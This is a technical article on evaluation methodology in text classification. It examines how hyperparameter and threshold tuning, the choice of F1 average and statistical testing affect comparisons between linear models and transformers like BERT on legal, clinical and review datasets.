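| UNFAIR-ToS, terms of service | 33 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

The ordinary BERT run used at most 512 tokens of each document. Searching 12 combinations of two input lengths, three learning rates and two dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training) raised micro-F1 by at most 1.8 points over the default settings. Splitting the documents into segments, as Chalkidis and colleagues had done, raised micro-F1 by 8.3 points on ECtHR (A) and 9.0 on ECtHR (B). The search didn't include splitting, the most useful change, so a longer search over the same settings would probably have made little difference.

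BERT's 2022 score of 68.3 on the Supreme Court opinions already used segments, and it was still almost 10 points below the SVM's. With 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, BERT could read at most 8,192 tokens. The opinions average 6,860 words, many of which take more than one token, so many opinions were probably still cut short. A BERT model pretrained on court decisions came much closer to the SVM, with 76.6.

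The SVM also improved when Lin and colleagues tuned its thresholds. It makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, and by default it assigns the label if the score is above zero. Lin and colleagues instead chose a threshold for each label by cross-validation, which often improves F1 for rare labels. On ECtHR (A), macro-F1 rose from 53.1 to 64.9, compared with 63.6 for the 2022 BERT. BERT's thresholds weren't tuned this way, and the SVM's 1.3-point lead might disappear if they were. Lin and colleagues argue that such methods are hard to apply to a network that learns all labels together, but researchers can at least adjust the thresholds after training. Scherp and colleagues, for example, tried two values for their encoders.

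A less visible difference is how the two sides use the validation texts. After choosing a linear model's settings, researchers normally retrain it on the training and validation sets combined. They rarely do this with BERT, because they use the validation set to decide when to stop training. Lin and colleagues retrained BERT on both sets, using the number of epochs that had worked best on the validation set. Its micro-F1 rose from 67.1 to 71.4 on SCOTUS and from 70.8 to 75.6 on EUR-LEX. On EUR-LEX, this moved BERT from 3.9 points behind the SVM with tuned thresholds to 0.9 points ahead.

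The training times are far apart:

| Dataset | SVM | SVM, tuned thresholds | BERT, ordinary run with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A) | 28 s | 59 s | 5 h 8 min |
| ECtHR (B) | 29 s | 1 min | 5 h 51 min |
| SCOTUS | 1 min 11 s | 2 min 11 s | 3 h 21 min |
| EUR-LEX | 4 min 2 s | 28 min 8 s | 38 h 14 min |
| LEDGAR | 28 s | 3 min 26 s | 43 h 48 min |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 2 s | 3 s | 4 h 5 min |

The SVM ran on an ordinary processor, while BERT's search used four graphics processors. Lin and colleagues conclude that a linear model takes so little time that researchers can use it to check whether their transformer is working properly. If BERT scores lower than a word-count model on ECtHR (A), they should check the length of the documents.

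### Undertuned transformers

The 13-point spread in published BERT scores comes from ohsumed, where accuracy ranges from 60.5% to 73.5%. Scherp and colleagues list the learning rates:

| Learning rate | BERT's accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000035 | 73.5 | Scherp and colleagues |
| 0.00005 | 71.5 | Scherp and colleagues |
| 0.00002 | 70.5 | Another paper |
| 0.00001 | 70.5 | Another paper |
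| 0.00001 | 68.7 | Another paper |
| 0.00005 | 65.7 | Another paper |
| Not reported | 60.5 | Another paper |

The SVM with short phrases scored 69.3% on this dataset, so it would beat three of these BERT models and lose to four. The learning rate explains only part of the spread in BERT scores. Scherp and colleagues gained 2 points by lowering it from 0.00005 to 0.000035, but two teams that both used 0.00005 were almost 6 points apart. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the lowest score came from poorly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate. The team that reported it also prepared the texts in its own way.

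Tuning alone can decide a close comparison. On 20 Newsgroups, Lin and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 85.3 for the linear SVM, 84.0 for BERT with default settings and 85.6 for BERT after a hyperparameter search. About a quarter of the posts are longer than 512 tokens, but splitting them into segments gave 84.9, slightly below the 85.6 from the ordinary tuned run.

Cunha and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00005 for all their BERT-sized transformers and searched only two input lengths and two batch sizes. That rate is above the 0.00001 to 0.00003 range that Reusens and colleagues took from the original RoBERTa paper. RoBERTa's leads in the Cunha study might therefore have been larger with a fuller search.

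### Undertuned linear models

The same study may have restricted logistic regression too. Cunha and colleagues searched values of C from 0.001 to 1 for logistic regression, but from 0.125 to 8,192 for the SVM. A C of 1 can impose a strong penalty on short texts, so the best value may have been above 1.

Judging by the scores, this was rarely a problem. Logistic regression and the SVM differ by more than one point of macro-F1 on only three of the 22 datasets, and logistic regression is ahead on two of them, by 8.3 points on Reuters90 and 2.3 on Yelp_2013. On the third, SST1, which contains film-review sentences with five grades, logistic regression scored 28.9 and the SVM 34.8. The limit could be responsible for that gap, because a strong penalty keeps the predicted probabilities close to the class proportions. The largest grade has about twice as many training sentences as the smallest, so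 the model may rarely have predicted the smaller grades. RoBERTa's 19-point lead on SST1 is measured against the SVM, so it would change only if a better-tuned logistic regression overtook the SVM.

The limit doesn't explain the low linear scores on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type of answer, because the SVM had a much wider search and scored 68.8, almost the same as logistic regression's 68.7. Removing stop words could explain them. The answer to a "who" question is usually a person and the answer to a "where" question is usually a place, so without those words a linear model has only the rest of the question to classify. It isn't known whether this happened. Training the SVM with and without the question words would settle it in seconds, and until someone does, the 26.7-point lead on TREC is weak evidence about what transformers add.

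### Features chosen for one side

Tuning also includes the choice of features. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) built a system to find cases of self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive at hospital. A language model first picks out possible cases and writes the evidence for each, such as the method and a summary. A smaller classifier then makes the final decision from the note and this evidence.

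The researchers chose the features by testing all 127 combinations of seven kinds of evidence, using only logistic regression, and keeping the combination with the highest F1. They then compared classifiers on those features, using the same 79,235 notes they had used to choose them. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.841 and BERT 0.813. ClinicalBERT had the highest F1 of the BERT-type models, at 0.817.

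This procedure favours logistic regression, because nobody looked for the features that suited BERT. However, the direct effect of the last step, choosing among the combinations of evidence, seems small. It raised logistic regression's F1 by only 0.4 points, from 0.837 with all seven kinds of evidence.

Unequal tuning may matter more. The classical models had a grid search, while the fine-tuned encoders trained for three epochs with a batch size of 64. If the training set had about 4,700 notes after screening, as a similar part of the data did, the encoders trained for only about 220 steps. But unequal tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the linear SVM also had a grid search and reached only 0.814. Logistic regression and linear SVMs usually score almost the same, so the 2.7-point gap suggests that the features suited logistic regression in particular, or that chance played a part.

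The ranking was different when the models had only the original notes. On notes from later years at the same hospital, ClinicalBERT scored higher than gradient boosting and logistic regression, with areas under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) of 0.874, 0.836 and 0.792 respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier was enough when it received the language model's evidence because that evidence had already made the important information explicit. This is plausible, and it means the result applies only to classifiers that receive such evidence.

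### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of choosing settings on the test set instead of the validation set. They trained 36,000 neural networks on two image datasets and three text tasks from GLUE, with eight models per dataset. In each of 30 runs per model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

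Choosing on the test set for all eight models raised each model's average reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points but hardly changed their ranking. The ranking was identical on three datasets, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but the best model stayed the same on all five.

The result was very different when only one model had this advantage. Of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, 18 moved up in the ranking. Three models on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, show why:

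| Model | Accuracy (%), tuned on validation set | Accuracy (%), tuned on test set |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53 | 70.45 |
| ALBERT | 68.35 | 70.03 |
| BERT | 67.85 | 69.60 |

BERT comes last if all three models use the same column, but its 69.60 beats the other two if it alone uses the test set. Using the test set inflates all three models' scores by similar amounts, so the inflation largely cancels unless only one model has it.

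This bias might not cancel out between a transformer and a linear model, a pair the study didn't compare. Suppose a model's settings are all equally good and their test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score from 30 independent trials would be about 2.0 points too high on average, and the best from seven about 1.4, while the score from a single default setting would have no such bias. A linear model's scores also probably vary less between trials, since it has no random seeds and models with neighbouring values of C label most texts the same way. Tuning both sides on the test set could therefore still favour the transformer.

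Tuning only one side on the validation set is a different problem because the improvement is real, and a transformer that gains 2 points from a better learning rate may well keep them on new texts. But if the baseline ran with default settings, the reported gap also includes any gain the baseline would have made from tuning. That gain could be zero, as with the SVM's thresholds on 20 Newsgroups, or almost 12 points of macro-F1, as on ECtHR (A). Readers can't subtract it from the gap because nobody ran the trials needed to measure it.

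## Which F1 is reported, and what does it leave out?

On one set of human-rights cases in the legal comparison, BERT's published micro-F1 was 2.6 points higher than that of the linear SVM with tuned thresholds, but its macro-F1 was 1.3 points lower. Both scores average F1 over the labels, so which model did better depends on the average used.

### Three averages

With more than two classes, researchers count the errors for each class k by treating it as positive and all the others as negative:

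F1ₖ = 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

If there are K classes, and nₖ of the N texts belong to class k, the usual averages are

micro-F1 = 2ΣTPₖ / (2ΣTPₖ + ΣFPₖ + ΣFNₖ)

macro-F1 = (1/K) × ΣF1ₖ

weighted F1 = Σ(nₖ/N) × F1ₖ

Suppose logistic regression and a transformer label the same 1,000 film reviews, of which 700 are positive, 200 negative and 100 mixed. The table shows how many reviews of each kind get each label:

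| True label | Logistic regression: positive | negative | mixed | Transformer: positive | negative | mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 680 | 15 | 5 | 620 | 20 | 60 |
| Negative | 40 | 155 | 5 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| Mixed | 60 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 60 |

These counts give the following scores:

| | Logistic regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, positive | 0.919 | 0.908 |
| F1, negative | 0.775 | 0.779 |
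| F1, mixed | 0.167 | 0.480 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.845 | 0.830 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.620 | 0.723 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.815 | 0.840 |

Logistic regression labels 15 more reviews correctly than the transformer, so it has the higher micro-F1. But it finds only 10 of the 100 mixed reviews, while the transformer finds 60. The transformer leads by 10 points on macro-F1 because the mixed class counts for a third of that score, even though it makes up only a tenth of the reviews.

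Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label and the model gives exactly one. Each wrong answer is then a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the true class, so both sums equal the number of errors, E. With C correct answers,

micro-F1 = 2C / (2C + E + E) = C / (C + E)

The micro-F1 of 85.3 that Lin and colleagues reported for the SVM on 20 Newsgroups is therefore its accuracy. Micro-F1 and accuracy differ in multi-label tasks, where a model can miss a label without adding a wrong one, and when researchers leave a class out of the sums. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) describes a micro-F1 from information extraction that omits the "default" class, the items with nothing to extract.

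The names are not always reliable either. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other systems' output, gives "micro average F1" as another name for ordinary F1 in a binary task. But micro-averaging usually means pooling the counts of both classes, which gives the accuracy. In the first example of 100 film reviews, that is 0.70, while ordinary F1 is 0.67.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that weighted F1 can rise when a test set gains texts that the model labels wrongly. If a model labels ten positive reviews correctly and calls all 20 negative ones "mixed", its weighted F1 is 10/30 = 0.333. If the test set then gains five positive reviews that the model also calls "mixed", F1 for the positive class falls from 1 to 0.8, but the weight of that class rises from 10/30 to 15/35, and weighted F1 becomes 0.343. This can't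 distort a comparison on a single test set, where the class sizes stay the same, but Opitz still found no clear reason to choose weighted F1 over accuracy.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

Researchers use the name macro-F1 for two different calculations. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". Averaged F1 is the mean of the class F1 scores, as defined above. For the F1 of averages, researchers first average precision and recall over the classes and then combine the two means:

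F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)

Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of averages is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. In the film example, switching to the F1 of averages on the same predictions raises logistic regression from 0.620 to 0.662 and the transformer from 0.723 to 0.729, which reduces the transformer's lead from 10 points to 7.

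Averaged F1 and the F1 of averages differ most when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. In an extreme case from the paper, a test set has 100 texts of class a and 10,100 of class b. The classifier labels every text of class a correctly but only 100 of class b, so it is right 2% of the time. Precision for a and recall for b are both about 0.01, while recall for a and precision for b are both 1. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so averaged F1 is also 0.02. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505. With an even number of classes, the difference can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, and with an odd number the limit is slightly lower.

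The two formulas usually differ by much less. In simulations with moderately uneven classes, Opitz and Burst found gaps of up to 2 points, which is still as large as many published leads. The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. In one of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaged F1. If a paper also reports macro-precision and macro-recall, readers can check which formula it used by comparing the harmonic mean of those two numbers, which is the F1 of averages, with the reported score.

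Few papers give the formula for the metric they report. Opitz read 42 papers describing classification tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and about 24% of them gave a formula. About 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric, and 14% gave a weak one, such as label imbalance. The other 74%, approximately, gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard". One team reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the F1 of averages.

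The choice of metric can change which system ranks first. In a 2017 SemEval task on the sentiment of tweets, two systems tied for first by macro-recall, the average of the recall for each class. When the top eight systems are ranked by macro-F1 instead, one of these two drops to fourth. The system that placed fifth in the task has the highest accuracy. Its recall is also much more even across the three classes, ranging from 64% to 70%, compared with 51% to 88% for the winner that did not drop.

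### How class sizes change the score

As with any constant guess, labelling every text positive gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positive texts. The table compares this score with that of a classifier that finds 80% of the positive texts and raises a false alarm on 10% of the negative ones, an example from Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*:

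| Share of positive texts | F1, everything labelled positive | F1, the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The classifier recognises both kinds of text at the same rate in every row, but its F1 ranges from 0.14 to 0.88. When 90% of the texts are positive, it scores below a model that ignores the text. An F1 of 0.60 can be a good result on one dataset and a poor one on another. Researchers who balance a test set whose positive class would be rare in real use raise F1 without changing the model.

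F1 also depends on which class the researchers call positive. Baygin and colleagues give a table with 40 true positives, 20 false positives, 10 false negatives and 930 true negatives, for an F1 of 0.727. Calling the other class positive raises the F1 to 0.984.

Better predictions for a rare label can raise macro-F1 more than better predictions for a common one, although macro-F1 is often said to give all classes equal weight. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider a multi-label task with two labels, one on half of the texts and the other on a tenth. Labelling everything positive gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, and a macro-F1 of 0.42. From there, perfect predictions for the rare label alone would raise macro-F1 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common label alone.

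### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

If a model's probabilities are accurate, a decision threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, but usually not the highest F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. The reasoning can be sketched in four steps:

1. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of positive texts plus the number of texts that the model labels positive.
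2. Labelling one more text positive adds 1 to the denominator. If the text has probability s of being positive, it adds 2s to the numerator on average.
3. A fraction rises if the ratio of what is added, here 2s/1, is larger than the fraction itself. F1 therefore rises if s is more than half the current F1.
4. Starting with the most probable text and working down, the model should stop when the next probability is below half the F1 reached so far.

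Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it can be far lower on a hard task. The proof assumes calibrated probabilities, which means, for example, that 30% of the texts given a probability of 0.3 are positive. In one of Baygin and colleagues' simulated datasets, the threshold chosen for F1 was 0.568, which suggests that the scores there were too high to be calibrated. An SVM's scores aren't probabilities. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) show in *Optimizing F-Measures* that some threshold still gives the best F1 as long as the scores put the texts in the right order. Researchers then have to search for it on validation texts.

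Under the rule, a model that has learned nothing labels every text positive. Such a model gives all n texts the same probability, p. If it labels c of them positive, its expected F1 is 2cp/(np + c), which grows with c and reaches its maximum, 2p/(1 + p), when every text is labelled positive. The rule sets the threshold at half that maximum, p/(1 + p), which is less than p, so every text passes.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles, choosing each term's threshold to maximise macro-F1. The model assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. One was "Platypus", for which the model had almost no useful evidence. The term's best attainable F1 was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002.

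### A lead that comes from the threshold

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, 100 of them positive. A paper compares a transformer with logistic regression at the default threshold of 0.5, and someone later tunes the threshold of logistic regression on validation texts:

| Model | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, threshold 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Logistic regression, tuned threshold | 72 | 35 | 28 | 0.696 |
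| Transformer | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0.700 |

The paper would report that the transformer leads logistic regression by 7.5 F1 points. Tuning logistic regression's decision threshold, without retraining, removes 7.1 of those points. At the default threshold of 0.5, logistic regression predicted the positive class too rarely to maximize F1, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.50. If the transformer's threshold was also left at its default, tuning it might restore some of the lead, so a fair comparison requires tuning both thresholds.

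Gains of this size also occur on real texts. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues tuned the thresholds of logistic regression on RCV1 (news stories with 101 labels) and Siam (texts with 22 labels). Macro-F1 rose from 40.9 to 52.9 on RCV1 and from 44.7 to 51.9 on Siam. Micro-F1 rose by only 3.5 and 2.2 points, because a threshold of 0.5 does most harm on rare labels, which contribute little to micro-F1. Weighting missed positives more heavily in training achieved most of the same improvement, raising macro-F1 to 48.5 on RCV1 and 51.7 on Siam.

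Tuning the threshold doesn't always help. *CLSGen* (2026), which fine-tunes language models to give both a probability and an explanation, reports that a threshold chosen for F1 on the development set did no better on the test set than 0.5. With few positive texts, the best threshold on the validation set may be best only by chance. Lipton and colleagues analysed this for a model that has learned nothing. If the highest-scoring text happens to be positive, labelling only that text as positive can give a higher F1 than labelling every text as positive. With 1% positives, this can happen in sets of up to about 9,900 texts.

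### True negatives, costs and calibration

Other scores rank the same three classifiers differently. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for positive texts and the recall for negative ones. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between true and predicted labels:

| | Logistic regression, 0.5 | Logistic regression, tuned | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.625 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
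| Matthews coefficient | 0.618 | 0.661 | 0.667 |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.744 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Total cost if a missed positive costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 510 | 315 | 330 |
| Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 and a missed positive 1 | 150 | 378 | 330 |

The transformer and the untuned logistic regression each make 60 errors, so they have the same accuracy. If missed positives are the more serious error, as in screening for self-harm, the tuned logistic regression is the best of the three despite its slightly lower F1. If false alarms are more serious, as when a program deletes messages without asking, the untuned version's errors do less than half as much harm as the transformer's.

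Maximising F1 implicitly sets a relative cost for missed positives and false alarms. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to minimising total cost when a missed positive costs 1 − F/2 and a false alarm costs F/2, where F is the best attainable F1. A missed positive therefore costs 1.9 times as much as a false alarm if F is 0.7, and nine times as much if F is 0.2. The ratio depends on how well the model can do, not on the harm that either error causes. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a threshold in a simulation where a missed positive cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold chosen for F1 had the highest F1 on the test set but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, while the lowest was 274.

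The best-known complaint about F1 is that it leaves out true negatives. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao and Shepperd, 2020) gives an example of two classifiers that each have five true positives, five false positives and five false negatives, and so an F1 of 0.5. One has five true negatives and does no better than guessing, while the other has 85 and correctly identifies 94% of the negative cases.

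However, these two classifiers have different test sets. When two models label the same texts, the number of negatives is fixed, so every negative that a model mislabels is one fewer true negative and one more false positive, which F1 counts. Leaving out true negatives therefore matters most when readers compare F1 across datasets or use a single F1 to judge whether a model is better than chance.

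F1 does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the final labels. At a threshold of 0.5, a positive text counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Baygin and colleagues distorted one set of probabilities in two ways, making one version underconfident and the other overconfident. All three sets give the same labels at that threshold, so their F1 is identical. Anyone who wants to send doubtful texts to a human reader would need the undistorted probabilities. Calibration may matter especially for transformers, since Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks are often overconfident.

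### The alternatives, and the case for keeping F1

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so no model gains an advantage from a better-chosen threshold. Average precision summarises the curve in one number by averaging precision as recall rises. A model that ranks texts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of positives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that an average precision of 0.30 is therefore a different result in a balanced dataset than in one with 2% positives. Average precision also includes thresholds that nobody would use, and it doesn't measure how well a user could choose a threshold.

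The choice of software can also change the result if a model gives only a few distinct scores, as language models may when prompted to rate their confidence. When Baygin and colleagues rounded one set of scores to seven values, the usual stepwise calculation gave 0.230, while joining the points with straight lines gave 0.412.

The Matthews coefficient uses all four counts:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

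The Matthews coefficient is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, and it doesn't change if the two classes swap names. Yao and Shepperd want it to replace F1 in research on predicting faulty software. They collected 4,017 comparisons of two classifiers from eight studies, and in 23% of them F1 and the Matthews coefficient ranked the two classifiers in opposite order. None of these comparisons involved sorting texts by topic or opinion, so the share may differ for those tasks.

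The coefficient also has faults. It depends on class sizes. For the classifier that finds 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, it falls from 0.70 when half of the cases are positive to 0.07 when one in 1,000 is. Opitz also gives a three-class example in which adding ten wrongly labelled texts raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.07.

Cost-weighted scores address the user's problem most directly. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends them for all classification tasks and advises against both the F1 family and the Matthews coefficient. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also argues that expected cost is better than F1. But these scores require someone to set a cost for each kind of error, and nobody can say what that cost is for a misjudged film-review sentence in a benchmark dataset. As a compromise for models that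 give probabilities, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging the losses over only the cost ratios that a user considers plausible.

F1 is still a reasonable choice when the positive class is rare and is the only one of interest. It comes from information retrieval, and Yao and Shepperd concede that the number of irrelevant pages a search engine correctly leaves out is enormous, often unknown and not very interesting. Searching a million tweets for mentions of a pie company is a similar task. F1 can also be calculated without specifying how bad each kind of error is, and it allows comparison with earlier results on the same test set.

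*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for F1. F1 belongs to a family of scores that satisfy basic requirements for a meaningful ranking, which an arbitrary average of precision and recall might not. But the paper adds that F1 sometimes ranks a set of classifiers exactly as precision or recall alone would. A reader who sees only F1 can't tell when this has happened.

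Each model's four counts fit on one line of a results table, and readers can calculate every score in the comparison above from them. To plot precision-recall curves or check calibration, readers also need the model's output score for each text.

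## When is a difference in F1 more than chance?

To judge whether one model's lead in F1 over another is due to chance, researchers need to know how much the lead would change if they repeated the experiment with new test texts, new training texts, a new random seed or other datasets. The four counts behind an F1 score don't show this, and most error bars in results tables cover only one or two of these changes.

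### Four sources of variation

A model's score depends on which texts are in the test set. A model that labels 90% of all texts correctly will have an accuracy between about 88% and 92% on 95% of test sets of 1,000 texts. The score also depends on the sample of training texts and, if training involves random choices, on the seed. Researchers also choose which datasets to report, and a model that leads on four datasets may trail on four others.

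Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources on five tasks, two of which used BERT. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 models, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Redrawing the training and test data changed the scores most. On the three classification tasks they checked, this change was about as large as expected from the size of the test set alone. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data. Repeating the search for settings produced about as much variance as varying the initial weights.

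A spread over seeds therefore usually leaves out the largest source. The common error bars and tests cover the following:

| Error bar or test | Test texts | Training texts | Seed | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test on one test set, one trained copy of each model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spread over seeds, with fixed training and test sets | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spread over cross-validation folds | Yes | Partly | If it changes between folds | No |
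| Test across datasets | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |

Authors don't always say which kind of error bar they use. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist under which authors should name the source of variation and state whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, and the standard error measures how uncertain their average is. With nine seeds and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the same results can look three times as precise when the bar shows the standard error.

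### The lucky seed

A fine-tuned transformer depends on the random seed, unlike logistic regression. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists the initial weights, the order of the texts and dropout as sources of randomness.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the random seeds. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs, the standard deviation was 6.9 points of accuracy, partly because some runs failed. The best of 625 runs reached 77.3%, compared with 70.0% and 70.4% in two earlier papers. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, the best BERT run scored 91.4, above the 89.2 published for XLNet, a newer model.

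These best scores overstate how well the models would do on new texts. Dodge and colleagues chose the best run using the same validation texts on which they reported its score, and RTE has only 277 of them. With so few texts, the standard error of a score is about 2.5 points, so the best run probably scored highest partly because those texts happened to suit it.

Seeds matter much less on some larger datasets. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa with five seeds per task. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs, and 18.2 points on one version of RTE, where accuracy averaged 69.6%. Two failed runs would explain the RTE results. The average and standard deviation would both match if three runs scored 84.5% and two scored 47.3%, which is what a model gets by always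 choosing the less common answer.

Reporting only the best seed favours the transformer over logistic regression. The average over seeds better estimates what a user would get from one training run. Zhou and colleagues cite a review that found more than half of 85 language-processing papers may have misused seeds, including 24 that used a single fixed seed.

### A paired test on one test set

Suppose two models label the same 1,000 texts. Only model A is right on 60 of them, and only model B is right on 40. On the other 900, both are right or both are wrong, so A's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher.

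McNemar's test uses only the 100 texts on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these texts. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, would then be 0.057. This p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05. With 5,000 texts and the same rates, the split is 300 to 200 and the p-value is about 0.00001.

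Many programs use an approximation instead of the exact calculation:

χ² = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

This gives a p-value of 0.046 for the 1,000 texts, so whether the result counts as significant depends on the formula used. A p-value this close to the limit is weak evidence whichever side it falls on.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because texts that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates the paired standard error by dividing the variance of the per-text differences by the number of texts and taking the square root. In the example, the difference is 1 on 60 texts, −1 on 40 and 0 on 900, so the standard error is 1.0 points. If the models had accuracies of 82% and 80% on separate test sets of 1,000 texts each, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points. Two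 models' separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference. The overlapping intervals for the SVM and XLM-RoBERTa on the Bangladeshi app reviews don't settle which is better.

McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the methods used to train them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed gave different labels to about 2% of the film-review sentences in SST-2. Retraining a transformer with another seed would therefore change its labels for some of the texts on which it and a linear model disagree. Running the test with several seeds would show how often this changes the result.

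### Why F1 needs resampling

Accuracy is an average over texts, so each disagreement changes it by the same amount. F1 isn't, and McNemar's test can miss a large difference in it. Take a test set with 100 positive texts and 900 negative ones:

| Model | TP | FP | FN | Errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.727 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0.625 |

If A finds every positive text that B finds, and wrongly flags every negative text that B does, then A alone is right on 30 positive texts and B alone is right on 30 negative ones. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 because these counts are equal, even though A's F1 is 10 points higher.

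A paired bootstrap estimates how much that lead would vary with the test set:

1. Draw 1,000 texts at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' F1 on the texts drawn, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

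For these counts, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 2 to 19 points. A is probably better on F1, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

A permutation test starts from the assumption that the two models are interchangeable:

1. Calculate the gap in F1.
2. For each text, toss a coin and swap the two models' answers if it lands heads.
3. Recalculate both F1 scores and the gap between them.
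4. Repeat this B times and count the b repetitions whose gap is at least as large as the original one in either direction. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If 4 of 999 repetitions reach the original gap, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. In the example with equal errors, it would be about 0.02. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) uses the same swapping procedure for BLEU, a translation score that also can't be calculated one text at a time. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) applies a different permutation test to medical images, shuffling the true labels to test whether a single model does better than chance. A low p-value from that test doesn't show whether one model beats another.

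Macro-F1 needs extra care when a class is very small. If only three of 1,000 test texts belong to a class, about 5% of bootstrap samples will contain none of them, and the F1 for that class in those samples will depend on how the software handles an empty class. Resampling each class separately avoids this.

Both procedures also assume that the texts are independent, but passages from the same interview are often related, as are posts by the same person. Drawing or swapping whole groups of related texts accounts for this. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of data from people with Parkinson's disease, resamples people rather than single records. Suppose 1,000 passages come from 100 interviews, ten from each, and the score differences within an interview have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be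 if the passages were independent, and the standard error is nearly twice as large.

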